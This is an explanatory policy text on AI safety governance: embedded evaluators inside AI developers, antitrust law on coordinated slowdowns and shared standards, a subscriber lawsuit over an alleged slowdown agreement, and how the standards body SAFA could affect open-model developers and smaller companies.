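An embedded evaluator works inside a company for much longer than an auditor under the accord, who might visit once a year. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes Amodei's September proposal to give staff from an organisation such as METR continuing access to a developer's systems, training and safety practices. They would check that the company follows its own procedures, report incidents as they happen and assess how its models behave.

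Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's November contracts with four outside assessors are the clearest example of such access, which can extend to unfinished models. Seeing a model during training helps evaluators considerably, because an evaluator who sees only the finished product may not be able to tell how a problem arose or whether the company noticed it.

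Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The evaluators would have similar access but less power. A bank supervisor works for the government, which can order the bank to change its conduct. The evaluators' proposed tasks are to check, report and assess, which would not let them stop a training run or a release. Their influence would depend on whether executives listen and on what they can tell other people.

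The right to publish therefore matters more for an embedded evaluator than for a bank supervisor. If a company can remove an unwelcome finding from a report, outsiders learn only what it wants them to know. The company needs some control, since a full account of a security flaw could help attackers. A reasonable contract might let it delay or remove dangerous technical details while leaving the evaluator free to publish its overall conclusion. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will publish its findings, but its work is closer to engineering than to auditing.

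Who pays the evaluators also matters. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and free computing. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs developers to let it in, so its independence also depends on how easily they could end the arrangement.

An evaluator who finds something alarming may have less legal protection than an employee. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose serious dangers, but an embedded evaluator usually works for someone other than the developer. Regulators may still be able to obtain what evaluators know. The FTC is investigating AI companies' disclosure and containment practices, and AI Central reports that the agency plans to compel testimony from METR as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers might respond by showing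 evaluators less, unless the law requires access.

A company can invite embedded evaluators without making an agreement with a competitor. They therefore raise few antitrust problems, and fewer than the other kinds of cooperation in this section.

### When cooperation becomes a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects in detail.

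| What competitors do together | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Share technical details of attacks and software flaws | Low risk if they leave out commercial plans |
| Develop a safety test | Usually lawful, and courts would weigh its benefits |
| Set a common safety standard | Usually lawful, but riskier if it shuts out rivals |
| Exchange release dates or research plans | Risky, because each could adjust its own plans to match |
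| Agree to delay training or release | Highest risk, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have kept the companies from sharing unreleased models. They would also have wanted to protect trade secrets, so antitrust law may not be the main obstacle.

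Felstead considers a coordinated pause the hardest case. Developers would tell one another when a model failed a safety test, and all would stop similar work until they had adequate safeguards. This might be the most useful form of cooperation, but it resembles a cartel agreeing to produce less. Holland & Knight warn that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict production. Companies would face less antitrust risk if they funded safety research together and each decided its own timetable.

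In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from a society of engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Developers would be making much the same argument if they defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing makes AI dangerous.

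AI developers that agree to a pause could argue that it was a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) discusses this defence. Suppose two companies build a test for biological dangers and agree not to release the models they are testing until the test is finished. A court might accept this short restriction because it is necessary for the project. An open-ended promise to slow down would be harder to justify.

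A court could not use the race models alone to tell an honest agreement to slow down from a cartel. In the worked example, developers would all earn more if they agreed to go slower, but cartel members also earn more by restricting output. Because profits rise in both cases, the court would need evidence that the danger was real and that the pause was no longer than necessary.

Common standards can also make products worse. Loupia cites a 2021 case in which the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers could similarly break the law if they agreed that none of them would do more safety testing than SAFA required. A standards body should therefore set a minimum and leave members free to exceed it.

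### Whether developers need a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also said that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver.

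Both companies may be right, because they seem to have different activities in mind. Technical talks about safety are usually lawful without a waiver. Amodei also wants developers to coordinate on limits, such as how much computing power they use for training or how far they use AI to improve AI. Those limits are much closer to a restriction on output.

Officials have been sceptical of antitrust exemptions for AI companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He reasoned that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption would let existing ones stop competing. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Jonathan Kanter, who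 ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

The companies' concern about legal uncertainty remains. In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on which joint projects were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies considered them outdated, but Ferguson dissented. Felstead suggests restoring the guidelines with a section on AI safety. The agencies did something similar for cybersecurity in 2014, when they stated that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to violate antitrust law. That statement does not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases.

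A developer can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The department is also reportedly considering new guidance. But guidance and favourable reviews only indicate how the department will act and do not prevent customers from suing, so a complete waiver would need an act of Congress.

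The White House Accord does not protect the companies from antitrust law either, even though it commits them to meet and set standards. Oil companies accused of fixing prices once argued that federal officials had known of their scheme and approved it, but the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval gave them no immunity.

Felstead proposes that Congress extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to outside review. The Act ensures that courts judge joint research by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it does not cover agreements to restrict output. The proposed exemption would be narrower than the one AI companies may want. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that they had asked Congress and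 regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate whether an exemption was needed.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers across the country. Much of their case concerns 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They also cite the July letter from employees of AI developers.

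The plaintiffs object to an agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, so in their view Anthropic's six-week delay is lawful as long as Anthropic decided on it alone.

Damages for an illegal slowdown could be large. If 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month and the slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them, they lose $50 million a month, or $300 million over six months. American antitrust law triples damages, so the companies would owe $900 million, and a court could make any one of them pay the whole sum. Anthropic earned that much in about five days in the third quarter of 2026, so the money alone might not deter it. Executives have more to fear from the criminal penalties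 for deliberate cartels, including prison.

The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required such complaints to include facts that suggest one, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. The public statements of support show that the four leaders held similar views, but not that they agreed on a pace. Anthropic and Google also continued to release models in the following weeks, which makes a firm agreement less likely. The case is probably still at an early stage, because courts often take many months to decide whether such a suit can proceed.

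There is no confirmed Justice Department investigation into a coordinated slowdown. In April the acting head of its Antitrust Division, Omeed Assefi, told Semafor that information-sharing among AI companies was "certainly something that we monitor", but he did not announce an inquiry. The FTC's investigation is separate and concerns how companies disclose and contain dangers.

### Preparing for regulation or replacing it

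SAFA could help prepare for public regulation by training auditors and testing rules for reporting incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits and licensed verifiers, and the government would have to decide who was qualified. Officials could adopt what had worked at SAFA, much as legislators did with safety frameworks.

The same work could also compete with government. If SAFA had more money and better-paid staff for testing models than CAISI, officials might depend on SAFA's results. Developers might then ask states to accept SAFA's approval in place of state requirements, as OpenAI asked California to do with the European code. The risk would be smaller if CAISI could see SAFA's full test results and repeat some of the tests.

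SAFA's founders first asked for federal oversight, which counts against the idea that they mainly wanted to keep the government out. The result may still be less regulation than there would otherwise have been. In the survey experiments, voluntary programmes reduced support for a law most when the whole industry took part, and the White House Accord covers most of the leading American developers. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes set up new organisations to respond to public worry, without necessarily solving the problem.

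Antitrust law makes it difficult for the industry to replace regulation completely. It does not allow companies to agree among themselves to slow down, but it protects their right to lobby together for a law that would slow all of them. Developers therefore have good reason to ask for legislation, whether they sincerely want a common pace or want a cartel with legal protection.

### Open models and smaller companies

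A standards body run by three leading developers could harm companies outside it. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in SAFA's first round of evaluations, but its standards could later apply to them if their models passed a capability threshold set by SAFA itself. These companies would avoid the cost of evaluation at first, but they might have little say over rules that later bound them.

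Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objects to rules "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". As a competitor, he also has a commercial interest, but his concern has a precedent. In the 1980s, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited people to join a private standards association and vote to keep plastic pipes out of its electrical code, which state and local governments routinely made law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law.

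Closed developers could do something similar by writing a standard that open models cannot meet. The White House Accord contains a milder version of the problem, because it requires companies to monitor their models during use. OpenAI can do this for models on its own servers, but the developer of an open model can't monitor copies that people have downloaded to their own computers. Meta and Nvidia have released open models and signed anyway, so they presumably expect a flexible interpretation. If Congress copied the wording into law, a court might interpret it more strictly.

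AI Central argues that the six signatories would benefit if this happened, because they already have the necessary staff, whom smaller developers would have to hire. The argument is weaker for small companies that build products on other developers' models, since the accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models. It is stronger for a developer just reaching the frontier that has to pay for an internal audit team before it earns much revenue.

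Existing antitrust law gives SAFA a reason to include open-model developers and smaller companies. Since 2004, standards bodies in the United States have been able to limit their antitrust damages if they use open procedures, balance the interests of those affected and allow appeals. The protection covers the body but not the companies that take part in it. To qualify, SAFA would probably have to give both groups a real vote on its standards.
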